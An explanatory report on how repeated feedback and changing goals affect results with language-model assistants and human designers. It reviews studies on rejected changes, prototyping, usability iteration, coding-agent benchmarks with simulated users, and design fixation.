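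A model can fail because it misidentifies the user's current goal, or because it identifies the goal correctly but still does something else. To separate these causes, the researchers asked GPT-5.1 to state the user's current goal after every turn of the maths conversations. It was right 96% of the time with two revisions but only 82% with two switches. They also gave GPT-5.5 a full and correct summary of the current goal at every turn of the database conversations. With two switches, the summary raised its score from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached when the whole task came in one message, so misidentifying the goal accounted for much of the loss but not all of it.

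### Changes that the user considers and rejects

Users also suggest changes and then drop them. The coordinator might ask whether each shift could have three people instead of two, then decide against it. The task is still the same, but the conversation now mentions three-person shifts.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested eight models on 414 tasks involving tool use, code, databases and maths. In one task, a chef buys four bags of onions, each weighing 50 pounds, at $1.50 a pound, and the model has to work out the cost. The user gives the details over several messages. After mentioning the four bags, the user does one of four things, and the right answer depends on which:

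| What the user does next | Right answer | Average accuracy on all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on with the task | $300 | 55.4% |
| Asks two clarifying questions | $300 | 51.0% |
| Suggests two bags and accepts the change | $150 | 49.9% |
| Suggests two bags and rejects the change | $300 | 47.4% |

All four figures are far below the 91.7% that the models scored with the original task in one message. This loss occurs even when the goal stays fixed. Within the conversations, a rejected change lowered accuracy by 8.1 points and an accepted one by 5.6. But the two harmless questions lowered it by 4.4, so much of the drop came from extra conversation of any kind. Compared with those questions, an accepted change lowered accuracy by another 1.1 points and a rejected one by another 3.6.

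Average accuracy still fell from 91.7% to 84.2% when the user put the whole task, the suggestion and the rejection into a single message, so length alone does not explain the effect of a rejected change.

The averages combine models that differed widely. Across the four kinds of task, the small model Qwen3-8B lost an average of about 19 points from a rejected change, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost only about 3. Claude Sonnet 5 lost nothing on average from an accepted change.

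Chen and colleagues suspect that models treat whatever the user has mentioned as still applying. To check, they examined conversations in which a model succeeded when the user suggested no change but failed when the user suggested one. When the user rejected the change, 60% of the wrong responses contained the rejected content. When the user accepted it, 31% contained the requirement it had replaced. In one task, the model had to calculate how much more one person earned than another. The user suggested raising the first person's pay from $0.80 to $0.90 per task and then rejected the idea, but GPT-5.6-Luna used $0.90 and answered $8 instead of $6. The percentages are weaker evidence than this example because they come from searching the whole response, including explanations and code comments, where a model could mention the rejected value without using it.

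Repeated suggestions did more harm, at least to four smaller models. These models got 47.6% of the tasks right without any suggestions, 32.2% after one rejected suggestion, and 26.8% after four different ones. Four pairs of clarifying questions reduced accuracy only to 39.5%. A user who thinks aloud about alternatives, as people usually do when working out what they want, may therefore make a small model less likely to follow their final decision.

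The researchers also trained the four smaller models to handle these conversations. A frozen copy of each model was given only the current version of the task, written out in full. The model being trained was given the whole conversation and learned to match the copy's predictions. Average accuracy rose from 40.3% to 51.1%. But after a rejected change, accuracy was only 38.6%, slightly below the 39.1% achieved by ordinary training on correct answers.

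The two studies' results seem to conflict on accepted changes, which lowered GPT-5.5's score very little in the first study but lowered most models' scores by several points in the second. However, Tack and colleagues tested revisions alone in three-turn conversations, whereas Chen and colleagues spread every task over more messages and included much weaker models. Both used simulated users who stated each decision clearly and always had a definite goal by the end. Neither study measured how often real users change their minds, or how models perform when a user drops an idea by not mentioning it again.

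A coordinator who has dropped several ideas could open a new chat and paste in only the requirements that still hold. This keeps the dropped ideas out of the conversation and resembles the summaries that helped GPT-5.5. But someone has to write the list, and if the agent compiles it from the old chat, it may include a dropped idea, such as three people per shift.

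## Where repeated feedback does reach the target

Repeated feedback has worked better when the goal stays the same. Researchers have tested this since the 1980s with student programmers, interface designers, people looking for flats and, most recently, coding agents. In most of these studies, the result improved from round to round. But the researchers measured different targets, and few checked whether the result met a need someone had at work.

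### Building first or specifying first

In 1982, seven teams of students in Los Angeles spent ten weeks writing the same program, a tool that estimates the time and effort a software project will take. Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt compared two approaches in *Prototyping Versus Specifying* (1984). Four teams wrote a requirements document and a design document before they delivered the program, and the other three demonstrated a prototype halfway through. Kwan and Berry note in *Specify First or Build First?*, a survey of such studies, that the course leaders reviewed both the documents and the prototypes. Every team therefore received feedback along the way, but only the three prototyping teams received it on running software.

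The prototyping teams put in about 45% less effort, an average of 325 hours against 584, and wrote about 40% less code. The experimenters then tried out every program and scored it from 0 to 10 on four qualities. Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), in *Prototyping and Specifying*, list the averages alongside those of two later teams, which combined the two approaches:

| Quality | Specifying | Prototyping | Mixed |
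|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 6.08 | 4.78 | 7.17 |
| Robustness | 5.13 | 3.89 | 7.84 |
| Ease of use | 3.25 | 4.67 | 7.00 |
| Ease of learning | 3.71 | 4.89 | 6.00 |

The target here was the experimenters' opinion after trying the program, not the opinion of a manager who had to plan a project with it. On that measure, the prototyping teams matched the specifying teams' total score with little more than half the work. The prototyping teams' programs were easier to use but did less and failed more often. One likely reason is that anyone watching a demonstration can see that a menu is confusing, whereas a missing function or a crash on unusual input shows up only if somebody thinks to try it. Another, described by Kwan and Berry, is that the specifying teams readily accepted new features as one more sentence in the document, while the prototyping teams had a better idea of how much work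 a feature would take and promised it only if they had time.

The task also suited prototyping, because the user interface took up about 70% of the code, while the calculations came from a published model and took up only 5% to 7%. The prototyping teams had more programming experience, an average of 53 months against 36, which may explain some of the time they saved.

Mathiassen and colleagues ran the experiment with the mixed teams in Denmark in 1990. Five students, in two teams, built the same product using Boehm's spiral model, in which developers repeatedly identify the main risks and decide whether a document or a prototype would resolve them better. These teams scored highest on all four qualities, but they also had better equipment, worked more hours and had helped to design the experiment. Two of the three raters had supervised them. Mathiassen and colleagues therefore put more weight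 on the pattern of the scores than on how high they were. The mixed teams did especially well on robustness, where the prototyping teams had been weakest.

Evidence from industry is consistent with this but can't establish the cause. Kwan and Berry describe a study of 29 products from 17 internet software companies, in which 14 industry observers usually rated products higher in quality if they had received market feedback earlier. But the companies reported only afterwards how complete each product had been when customers first saw it, and well-run companies might both seek feedback early and build better products.

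Rounds of feedback can also work on text. Kwan and Berry describe how a student, Lihua Ou, wrote a drawing program for Berry, using the user's manual as the specification. She had planned two months for requirements, but Berry kept sending the manual back, and she spent almost five months on eleven versions. Some of the revisions cleared up large misunderstandings. Writing the code then took 1.7 months instead of four, and she finished within the ten months she had planned. Berry was an unusually well-prepared client because he had already used several prototypes of the program.

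### Usability from one version to the next

Interface designers commonly test a version on users, revise it and test again. Nielsen (1993), in *Iterative user-interface design*, reports four case studies in which overall usability improved by a median of 38% per iteration and 165% from the first version to the last. The two figures fit a process of about three revisions, because 1.38³ ≈ 2.63, a gain of 163%. (Medians needn't multiply like this, so it is only a rough check.)

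*The Value of Iterative Design* (Bailey, 2005) describes a more controlled study from 1993, in which each programmer built a system and then improved it after usability tests. Over three or four iterations, users completed 16% more tasks, and their performance time improved by 26%.

These studies measured which tasks people could complete with the interface, so a version that only looked good would not have scored well. But testers can set only the tasks they think of. If the charity's coordinator tested her scheduler by looking up who works on Friday, she might get faster with every version without testing the late-shift rule.

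*Conducting Iterative Usability Testing on a Web Site* describes four rounds of testing on a US Census Bureau website. Usability rose over the first three rounds and fell in the fourth, so not every round helps. We also can't tell from any of these figures whether refining one design led to better usability than starting with several in parallel would have.

### Choosing a flat by criticising examples

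Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011) came closer to measuring an informed judgement in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*. They built a student housing search tool that uses *example critiquing*. The tool shows a few flats, the student says what is wrong with them, and the tool uses the criticism to choose the next ones.

Such a tool has to remember earlier criticisms. Suppose a student wants somewhere cheap, unfurnished and less than ten minutes from the university. These are four of the seven flats in an example that Viappiani and colleagues give:

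| Flat | Rent in francs | Minutes to university | Furnished |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a room | 400 | 17 | Yes |
| B, an apartment | 600 | 14 | No |
| C, a studio | 600 | 5 | No |
| D, an apartment | 800 | 7 | No |

The student would like C best. A tool without memory starts with the cheapest flat, A. She objects to the furniture, so it moves to B. She objects to the distance, so it moves to D, the flat most like B that is close enough. She objects to the rent, and it goes back to B. The tool can alternate between B and D forever without showing her C. A tool that keeps all her criticisms reaches C after the first two.

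Memory doesn't help with a preference she never mentions. One version of the tool therefore gives half of its six places to *suggestions*, which are flats that would become her best choice if she turned out to have a further preference. It ranks them by the probability

p = 1 − (1 − P₁δ₁)(1 − P₂δ₂)(1 − P₃δ₃)…

with one factor for each attribute she has not mentioned. P is the chance that she has a preference about that attribute, and δ is the chance that such a preference would put this flat ahead of all those currently above it. For flat C, when she has mentioned only the rent, Viappiani and colleagues set every P to 0.5 and calculate δ as 0.5 for the type of flat, 0.2 for distance and 0.5 for furnishing. That gives p = 1 − 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.75 ≈ 0.49, the highest of the seven.

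They tested the tool on 40 people, mostly undergraduates, who searched once with suggestions and once without. Afterwards, the participants went through all 100 available flats and named the one they truly liked best. Accuracy is the share whose choice with the tool was that flat:

| Order | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions, then with them | 45% | 80% |
| With suggestions, then without them | 72% | 67% |

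The second group went through an average of 6.25 further rounds without suggestions and got no closer to their best flat, since the fall from 72% to 67% is about one person. Rounds seem to have helped mainly when they brought out a preference the student had not yet stated. Among participants who missed their best flat in the first search, 83% of those who then stated more preferences found it in the second, compared with 45% of the others. In a separate online trial, people went through about three rounds with or without suggestions, but they added an average of 1.46 preferences with suggestions and 0.64 without. The suggestions thus helped draw out people's preferences about flats, as DiscoverLLM's drafts were meant to do for writing.

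In an earlier comparison, *Evaluating Preference-Based Search Tools* (2006), the same researchers found that people using example critiquing were almost three times as accurate as people filling in a form, with only slightly more effort.

The participants knew the full list when they judged, but none of them had to live in the flat, so they could not change their minds after discovering a problem such as a noisy neighbour. Some may also have stood by an earlier choice to be consistent, which would raise the accuracy figures.

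### Coding agents with up to eight turns

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven coding agents on 72 bug-fixing tasks, each presented as a conversation with a simulated user. The researchers chose in advance what this user could reveal, such as the symptom and a guess at its cause. Hidden tests ran after every turn, and the user's next message depended on which tests still failed. The conversation ended when every test passed or the turns ran out. The target was therefore the behaviour the project's maintainers chose when they fixed the bug. If a test rejected a working repair over a detail such as a function's name, the system could substitute an equivalent test, as long as the original faulty code still failed it.

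These are the percentages of tasks that four of the agents had resolved by the end of each turn:

| Turn | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6-Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 31.9 | 12.5 | 18.1 |
| 2 | 56.9 | 47.2 | 38.9 | 27.8 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 62.5 | 55.6 | 36.1 |
| 4 | 76.4 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 44.4 |
| 5 | 79.2 | 75.0 | 77.8 | 51.4 |
| 8 | 80.6 | 76.4 | 81.9 | 56.9 |

Claude Fable 5.1 resolved the most tasks in one turn, but GPT-6-Astra resolved the most in eight, so a test of first attempts would have ranked the two models incorrectly for a user willing to take eight turns.

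The curves flatten partly because of how the tasks are designed. In 22 of them, the user mentions a second bug only after the agent has fixed the first, so no agent could finish them in one turn. The other 50 tasks stop after five turns. In each turn from the second to the fifth, GPT-6-Astra resolved between 24% and 34% of the remaining tasks, so its gains shrank mostly because fewer tasks were left, rather than because feedback was losing its effect. Claude Opus 5's rate fell from 43% in the second turn to 12% in the fifth, although only 17 tasks were left by then.

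In one task, the user complained that a date object could not go into a JSON file and suggested an option to return text instead. The agent added one with a fixed format. The user then wanted to choose the format, and the agent allowed that. When the user reported that calls using an argument named "pattern" still failed, the agent added the argument, and every test passed. The first two versions had done what the user asked at the time, so the later turns supplied missing information as well as correcting mistakes.

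Wu and colleagues based the user's manner on 13,530 real sessions in which developers changed code with a company's internal assistant. About 24% of these sessions began with a vague symptom, such as "The export looks off." Another 19% began with a clear symptom and a correct idea of the cause, and only about 3% with a mistaken idea.

To measure the effect of the user's manner, the researchers ran four agents on the 50 single-bug tasks twice, once with a user who was always clear and correct and once with a user whose manner varied as in the real sessions. An agent scored 1 for resolving a task in the first turn, 0.8 in the second and so on down to 0.2 in the fifth. With the realistic user, GPT-6-Astra's average fell from 0.656 to 0.580, DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash's from 0.628 to 0.562 and Claude Opus 5's from 0.688 to 0.668. Kimi-K3's rose from 0.428 to 0.470, which suggests that chance can shift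 these scores by a few hundredths. Vague and mistaken messages seem to delay agents more than they prevent them from resolving tasks.

Scores differed more between tasks with clear openings and tasks with vague ones. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 0.656 on the clear tasks and 0.388 on the vague ones, and nine of the other ten agents also did worse on the vague ones. But the two groups contained different tasks, and the 17 with vague openings may have been harder for other reasons.

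The simulated users could be wrong only about the cause of a bug. Even the stubborn ones conceded when the agent produced a test result or pointed to the code. None held a false belief about their own needs, as the coordinator did when she insisted that Tomasz was free on Wednesdays.

### Requirements that emerge through review

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-INTERACT*, compared a conversation with a complete specification. They took 75 programming tasks and gave each to the agents in two forms. In one, the agent received all the requirements at once. In the other, a simulated user opened with a brief request, reviewed the agent's plan and code, and added requirements gradually until the agent had them all. This user could read and search the code but not run it. The same checks then scored the final program in both forms:

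| Agent | Complete specification | Requirements through review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% |

This is consistent with the results from UserSWE. Wu and colleagues compared later turns with the first turn, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues compared a whole conversation with a request that left nothing out. Feedback can greatly improve the result of a vague request and still leave it well below what a full specification would have produced.

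Requirements that stayed hidden accounted for only a minority of the shortfall. A language model compared each program with a list of the task's goals, and judged that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 eventually addressed more than 90% of those goals on average. Another model classified the causes of 287 failed attempts. About a third of the causes were technical mistakes. Another third were requirements that the user had stated earlier but the agent never built, though newer agents may forget less. Only about 12% were requirements that the user never mentioned.

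Some models playing the user also reviewed the work more thoroughly than others. GPT-5.5 inspected Claude Opus 4.8's work about 90 times per task, compared with 19 for Claude Opus 4.7. With GPT-5.5 as the user, the agent's success rate rose from 22.7% to 30.7%, or six more tasks out of 75. Two of the other four agents did slightly worse with GPT-5.5, so closer inspection didn't reliably improve results.

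An automatic test in every round would expose a fault like a forgotten requirement, but SWE-Interact ran its scoring tests only at the end. The two benchmarks also used different tasks and agents, so we can't attribute the gap between 80% and 27% to when the tests ran.

### What the successes have in common

The goal stayed the same in all these studies. The student programmers had a published cost model, the flat-hunters had to keep the same preferences for only one session, and the maintainers had fixed the bugs before any agent saw them. Revision was also easy. A new list of flats takes no effort to produce, and even eleven versions of a manual took less time than rewriting a finished program might have.

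Feedback removed errors that people or tests could detect. People watching a prototype could see a clumsy interface, and the hidden tests in UserSWE reported every remaining failure. Repeated feedback helped less with errors that nothing exposed, such as weaknesses in the prototypes' robustness. The usability studies and UserSWE also repeated their checks after each revision, so they could catch repairs that broke something else.

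These features overlap with the conditions for a guarantee, but no experiment here varied them one at a time. The flat search came closest to doing this. The same people had the same goal and could revise freely in both searches, but the extra rounds helped only when the tool showed them flats that could bring out a missing preference.

The coordinator's scheduling agent has some of these advantages, since her late-shift rule is stable and it can redraw a rota in seconds. But it can't check the rota against a rule nobody has told it.

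### How real users differ from simulated ones

Both coding benchmarks use language models to play the user. Two other studies had people play the user instead and kept the agent the same. These studies used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks such as changing a flight or returning an order.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people for 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative: they supplied complete information early, showed little real uncertainty and, when the agent made a mistake, tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that inflates agents' success rates. The simulators also rated the agent too generously, and GPT-5.1 overrated it by 18% of the scale overall. On an index of resemblance to real users from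 0 to 100, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Models trained specifically to imitate users scored at most 67.2.

Simulated customers don't always overstate an agent's success rate, though. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested an agent based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and found that its success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the customer. They then gave 18 of the tasks to people. On tasks the agent had failed five times out of five with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with participants in the United States. On tasks it had completed three times out of five, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time. Chance may explain some of the gap between 0% and 30.8%, because an agent with a true success rate of 30% will fail five times in a row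 about once in six.

The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). This gap remained after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI, so a single simulated customer can't represent both groups.

Wu et al. and Raghavendra et al. tried to make their simulated users more realistic by copying how developers write, but a realistic tone doesn't determine when the user stops giving feedback. In UserSWE, the user keeps objecting as long as any test fails and turns remain. This rules out *false convergence*, in which the user stops giving feedback and accepts a result that misses the target.

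A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that after each turn a real user accepts a failing program one time in five. We can then multiply the number of tasks that GPT-6-Astra newly resolved in each turn by 0.8 for every turn before it:

9 + 19 × 0.8 + 12 × 0.8² + 11 × 0.8³ + 5 × 0.8⁴ + … ≈ 40

That is 40 tasks out of 72, or 56% instead of 81.9%. Claude Opus 5, which resolved more tasks early, would fall only to 63% and overtake it. The one-in-five figure is invented, but any user who sometimes overlooks a failure will end up with fewer working programs than the simulated user, and will believe that some of the broken ones work.

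Even the people in the two τ-bench studies were playing customers, with written instructions about what the customer wanted, so someone else had set their goals too. They could lose patience or explain themselves badly, but they had no reason to realise halfway through that they needed something else.

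## How early framings fix what users ask for

The conversation can change what real users want. Suppose the agent's first rota has fixed shifts. The coordinator could compare it with what she had in mind, or she could start thinking in terms of fixed shifts and ask only for adjustments to them. In that second case, her later requests would follow from the draft as much as from the charity's needs.

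If she keeps doing this after learning something that counts against fixed shifts, that is *lock-in*, where an early framing or guess continues to shape the result after evidence against it arrives. Language models can also persist in an early guess, but lock-in can occur in the user even when the model follows every correction perfectly.

### What users remember when asked again

A user who has described her needs once may find it harder to think of the ones she left out. When people have to recall a situation repeatedly, they tend to repeat what they recalled the first time and omit other relevant information. Psychologists call this *retrieval-induced forgetting* and had studied it in settings such as eyewitness testimony. In *Investigating Retrieval-Induced Forgetting During Information Requirements Determination*, Appan and Browne (2010) found it in requirements work too, where analysts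 often interview the same users several times. The effect appeared over both short and longer intervals, although users might have been less prone to it because they have learned about their work over a long period. Appan and Browne consider it a threat to iterative development as well as to traditional methods.

In a chat, the agent might ask the coordinator whether it should know anything else about the volunteers' shifts. She may go through the ordinary week again, correct one of Ruth's days and feel that she has been thorough, but still not think of the monthly delivery. Asking which days differ from the others would probably work better than repeating the first question.

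An analyst can also introduce a mistake that the user then repeats. The *misinformation effect* is people's tendency to recall false information they received after an event instead of what they originally saw or learned. When experimenters introduced misinformation during requirements elicitation, users gave less accurate requirements, even about facts and beliefs from their own experience. Users were more vulnerable to the effect in interviews than in surveys. It is unclear whether a chat with an agent is more like an interview or a survey, since the agent converses like an interviewer but the user knows it isn't a person.

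A false detail in the agent's summary is worse for a feedback loop than an omission because the user ends up confirming it. Suppose the charity has always had two people on late shifts, but the agent writes "one" in its summary of the conversation. The coordinator reads the summary quickly, and when the agent later asks about staffing, she answers "one". Her answer looks like independent support for the agent's number, but she got that number from the summary.

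Research on witnessed events gives some reason to doubt that users are safer if they state their needs before the agent summarises anything. Wulff, Karanian and colleagues (2025), in *Timing of pre-retrieval warnings matters in reducing memory errors*, note that the misinformation effect is larger when people have taken an earlier memory test. A chat does keep the user's first statement on the screen, so she can check a summary against it, but this doesn't help with a requirement she never typed, such as late shifts needing two people.

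### Wishes that turn into requirements

Small changes in how a wish is worded can affect what people design in response. Mohanani, Ralph and Shreeve (2014), in *Requirements fixation*, gave 42 people the same 25 wishes for a health and fitness app. Half received them as "requirements", such as "The system shall measure calorie intake". The other half received them as "ideas", with "might" in place of "shall". Everyone had an hour to design the app on paper. Two judges then scored the shuffled, anonymous designs for originality from 1 to 5.

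The designs based on "requirements" were less original (U = 116.5, p = 0.004). Pairing each of the 21 designs in one group with each of the 21 in the other gives 441 pairs, and U is the number of pairs in which the "requirements" design scored higher, with ties counted as half. The "requirements" design scored higher in only about a quarter of the pairs, compared with the half we would expect if the wording made no difference.

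Colleagues objected that originality is only one part of good design. Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph (2019), in *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*, therefore had the same designs scored for practicality, meaning how straightforward and suitable for actual use they were. They also ran a second experiment with 34 students in Finland, in which the "requirements" came sorted into five levels of priority. These are the average scores:

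| Experiment | Wording | Originality | Practicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ideas | 3.43 | 2.52 |
| First | Requirements | 2.67 | 3.48 |
| Second | Ideas | 3.06 | 1.94 |
| Second | Requirements with priorities | 2.06 | 3.12 |

Stricter wording made the designs less original but more practical. Mohanani and colleagues suspect the word "requirement" leads designers to think somebody has already understood the problem. Their evidence for this explanation is weaker than their evidence for the effect. Participants rated the list as more important when it contained "requirements", but those who rated it as more important did not produce clearly less original designs.

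*How Templated Requirements Specifications Inhibit Creativity in Software Engineering* (Mohanani, Ralph and colleagues, 2021) studied what designers were thinking by recording nine pairs of professional developers and twelve pairs of students as they discussed the same task. All of them worked from the list with priorities, and many of its entries were deliberately ill-considered or inconsistent. The researchers counted 298 instances of critical thinking and 1,006 of *fixation*, mostly cases in which a pair accepted something, or rejected something new, without discussing it.

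In more than half of the instances of fixation (517), pairs accepted their own early ideas. Thirteen pairs explicitly rejected ideas that departed from their first design. The pairs questioned a requirement only four times, and only one pair said they needed to consult the client about something ambiguous. Developers with more experience showed more fixation (a correlation of 0.53).

This study can't show that the wording caused the fixation, because no pair worked from "ideas". The ratio of about three to one also depends on how the researchers counted. They treated immediate agreement to a good early idea as fixation, although a busy team could hardly debate every idea it had.

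These results matter for the requirements files that some developers have their assistants write. People often express wishes tentatively in conversation. The coordinator might remark that it could be nice to colour the names by team, and the agent might record that the program *shall* colour names by team. A week later, that line looks as firm as the one about who is free on Wednesdays. The experiments suggest that whoever works from the file will be less inclined to question the colour requirement. They don't show that the coordinator would treat her own remark as settled, because the participants were designing from someone else's wishes.

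Mohanani and colleagues suggest recording how important each wish is and how strong the evidence for it is. For the coloured names, the file could note that the coordinator mentioned them once and did not seem to mind either way.

### When people stop asking

An early framing also affects when people decide that they have asked enough. Pitts and Browne (1998), in *Investigating Evaluative Stopping Rules in Information Requirements Determination*, describe four *stopping rules*, which are the tests that people apply, often roughly, to judge whether they have enough information:

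- *Magnitude threshold:* the analyst stops on feeling sufficiently sure overall.
- *Difference threshold:* the analyst stops when the latest answer adds too little.
- *Mental list:* the analyst stops when every item on a list in their head has an answer.
- *Representational stability:* the analyst stops when their picture of the problem is no longer changing.

Both rules depend on how the analyst already sees the problem, so a loop can settle and satisfy either rule without being accurate. An analyst who thinks of a rota as matching people to free days has a short list in mind: shifts, names and days. With a difference threshold, the analyst might ask about print size and file format, learn little, and stop just before asking about rest between shifts. The representational stability rule can fail in the same way, because the analyst's picture stops changing once all the questions are based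 on it.

*Stopping Behavior of Systems Analysts During Information Requirements Elicitation* (Pitts and Browne, 2004) identified the rules that 54 practising analysts used in a laboratory task to decide when to stop gathering requirements. Analysts who used certain rules obtained more requirements, and more complete ones, than the others. Experience influenced which rule an analyst applied. The study did not assign the rules at random, so the analysts with the best results may also have been better at interviewing in other ways.

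Users also have to decide when to stop. The coordinator may well use the representational stability rule and approve the rota because the last two versions looked much the same to her. In their earlier paper, Pitts and Browne proposed prompts to push analysts past their usual stopping point, for example by having them build scenarios or think of counterarguments. An agent could ask the coordinator to describe a week in which this rota would go wrong. She might then think of a late shift followed by an early one, which she had no reason to do while checking names and dates.

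### Consistent choices from an arbitrary start

A first number can influence later judgements even when it has nothing to do with the subject. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) ran six experiments on how people value familiar products and simple experiences. In one, which they summarise in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, they sold business students goods such as wine, books and computer equipment. They first asked the students whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, which are essentially random.

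The students then priced the goods themselves. Those whose numbers were in the lowest fifth valued a bottle of Côtes du Rhône at an average of $8.64, while those in the highest fifth valued the same bottle at $27.91. The two groups had no reason to differ in their taste for wine. Yet each student's later prices were sensible in relation to the first one, with better products priced higher. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness. In simplified form,

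price of a product = k × relative worth of the product

The student's tastes determine the bottles' relative worth, and the arbitrary number partly determines the scale k. A student who thinks one bottle is worth twice as much as another will price it twice as high whatever k is. So comparing the prices with each other will show that they are consistent, but not that k was arbitrary.

The coordinator could make the same kind of choice. Suppose she has never thought about how early the program should remind volunteers of their shifts, and the first draft reminds them four days ahead. She asks for twice as much notice for new volunteers and half as much for experienced ones, so they get eight days and two. If the draft had started at two days, the same reasoning would have given them four days and one. Both sets of corrections are consistent, and she can't tell which is better by comparing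 one group of volunteers with another. To tell, she would have to find out whether people forget their shifts.

Ariely and colleagues conclude that the effect does not shrink as people gain experience with a good, is not limited to cash prices, and cannot be a rational response to information. The last conclusion does not fully apply to an agent's draft. Four days may be what most scheduling programs use, and if so, the coordinator can reasonably stay near it.

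### Keeping the first approach that works

Users can also get stuck because their first approach succeeds. In *Studying Design Fixation with a Computer-Based Task*, Neroni, Vasconcelos and Crilly (2017) analysed how 36 people with engineering qualifications played a computer game about building the cheapest bridge that would carry a train. The players could test and revise each bridge as often as they liked, with no time limit.

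Half of them began with five rivers where a bridge would hold only if it used every available anchor point. The other half did the same tasks in a mixed order, starting with one in which using every anchor point would have exceeded the budget. In four of the tasks both approaches worked, but leaving out some anchor points was cheaper. In these tasks:

| | Began with five tasks of one kind | Began with mixed tasks |
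|---|---|---|
| People who used the dearer approach at least once | 15 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Share of bridges that used the dearer approach | 47% | 18% |

The first group's bridges cost about 10% more on average over the whole game, though the two groups tested about the same number of versions per bridge (2.44 and 2.23). Feedback did not correct the first group's habit because the test showed only whether a bridge held, and the more expensive bridges held too.

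A tolerable first draft could therefore be harder to abandon than a bad one. The coordinator would have asked for a different kind of rota if the first had been unusable, but if it more or less works, she will probably ask for improvements to it. However, the engineers formed their habit over five tasks, whereas a user may see only one draft before starting to revise it, so the experiment is better evidence that people can get stuck this way than of how often they do in a chat.

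One remedy is to compare several drafts before revising any of them. The coordinator tends to look for mistakes in a rota when it is the only one she sees. If she sees a fixed rota and a rotating one together, she also has to say which she prefers and why. The engineers who encountered both approaches early did better, which gives this idea some indirect support.

But the drafts have to differ in ways that matter. According to *FocusGen* (2026), several design tools generate alternatives from the user's own input, which keeps the user within their existing view of the problem. If the coordinator asks for three options and gets three fixed rotas with the names in a different order, she learns nothing about rotating shifts. The flat-search tool avoided this problem by making suggestions that tested for preferences the student hadn't mentioned.

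Drafts can also look too finished. The sketching tool *Inkspire* (2025) shows some AI images at low resolution because its designers think polished images could lead to fixation. For the rota, a rough outline of one week under each system might be enough for the coordinator to choose between them.

### Starting from an AI's draft

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether generative AI makes fixation worse. *FocusGen* cites one in which people using AI image generators had fewer and less varied ideas than people using traditional sources of inspiration. But *Inkspire* notes that much of the research suggests AI helps people come up with more ideas, and describes the recent experiments on fixation as contradictory.

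Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, followed people from the AI's first draft to the text they submitted. In one randomised trial, 200 people wrote a short story, and in another, 400 wrote a sales pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group had to use an assistant based on GPT-5 mini at least once, and the rest wrote alone. Before writing, everyone in the story trial had up to five minutes to plan without AI.

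Of the participants who wrote a story with the assistant, 91% asked it for at least one complete draft. These drafts were very similar, and many began with the narrator waking up somewhere. The researchers measured similarity partly with *embeddings*, which represent a text's meaning and style as a list of numbers. By these measures, the first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the submitted texts were, so most participants evidently did not just accept the assistant's draft.

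But the finished texts written with AI were still more alike than those written without it, and the difference was statistically significant in 19 of 28 comparisons. In the story trial, participants' word choice became about as varied as that of people writing alone, but the structure and style of their stories remained more alike. We would expect this pattern if people corrected what they could easily see and kept the underlying plan. Similarly, the coordinator might change names and times in a fixed rota without asking whether the shifts should be fixed.

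Jo and Raghavan also offered some participants a bonus for originality and others a bonus for technical quality. In the camera trial, AI users rewarded for originality wrote more varied pitches on six of seven embedding measures, though still less varied than those of people writing alone. In the story trial, this group spent up to 50% more time writing prompts, but their stories did not become correspondingly more varied. Jo and Raghavan think most of the recovered variety came from participants' own editing. If so, rewriting part of a first draft by hand may be a better way to move away from it than giving more rounds of instructions.

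Participants who kept little of the AI's text generally wrote stories as varied as those written without AI. But participants chose how much to keep, so those who kept little may have started with firmer ideas. People with more experience of AI tended to keep more of its text.

The trials show that access to the assistant made texts more alike, but not that it led anyone away from what they wanted to write. The measures compare texts with one another, not with each writer's plan. If the assistant suggested an ending that several writers preferred to their own, their stories would become more similar without any of them losing anything.

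The results of an experiment on opinions are similarly ambiguous. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers received an AI-written paragraph about a proposition and had to edit it until it reflected their own opinion. They edited far less often and made far smaller changes than the researchers had anticipated, so the researchers departed from their planned analysis. A count of edits can't show whether the paragraphs already matched the writers' opinions or the writers read a fluent statement close to their view and took it as their own.

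### When narrowing is useful

Some narrowing is necessary because nobody can finish a design while keeping every possibility open. Once the coordinator settles on fixed shifts, she can work out how to handle holidays and swaps, and volunteers can plan their weeks around the rota. The wording experiments support this, since the designs based on "requirements" were more practical. Mohanani and colleagues recommend the stricter wording for projects that call for a conventional solution. In Jo and Raghavan's trials, the texts written for originality scored somewhat lower on technical quality.

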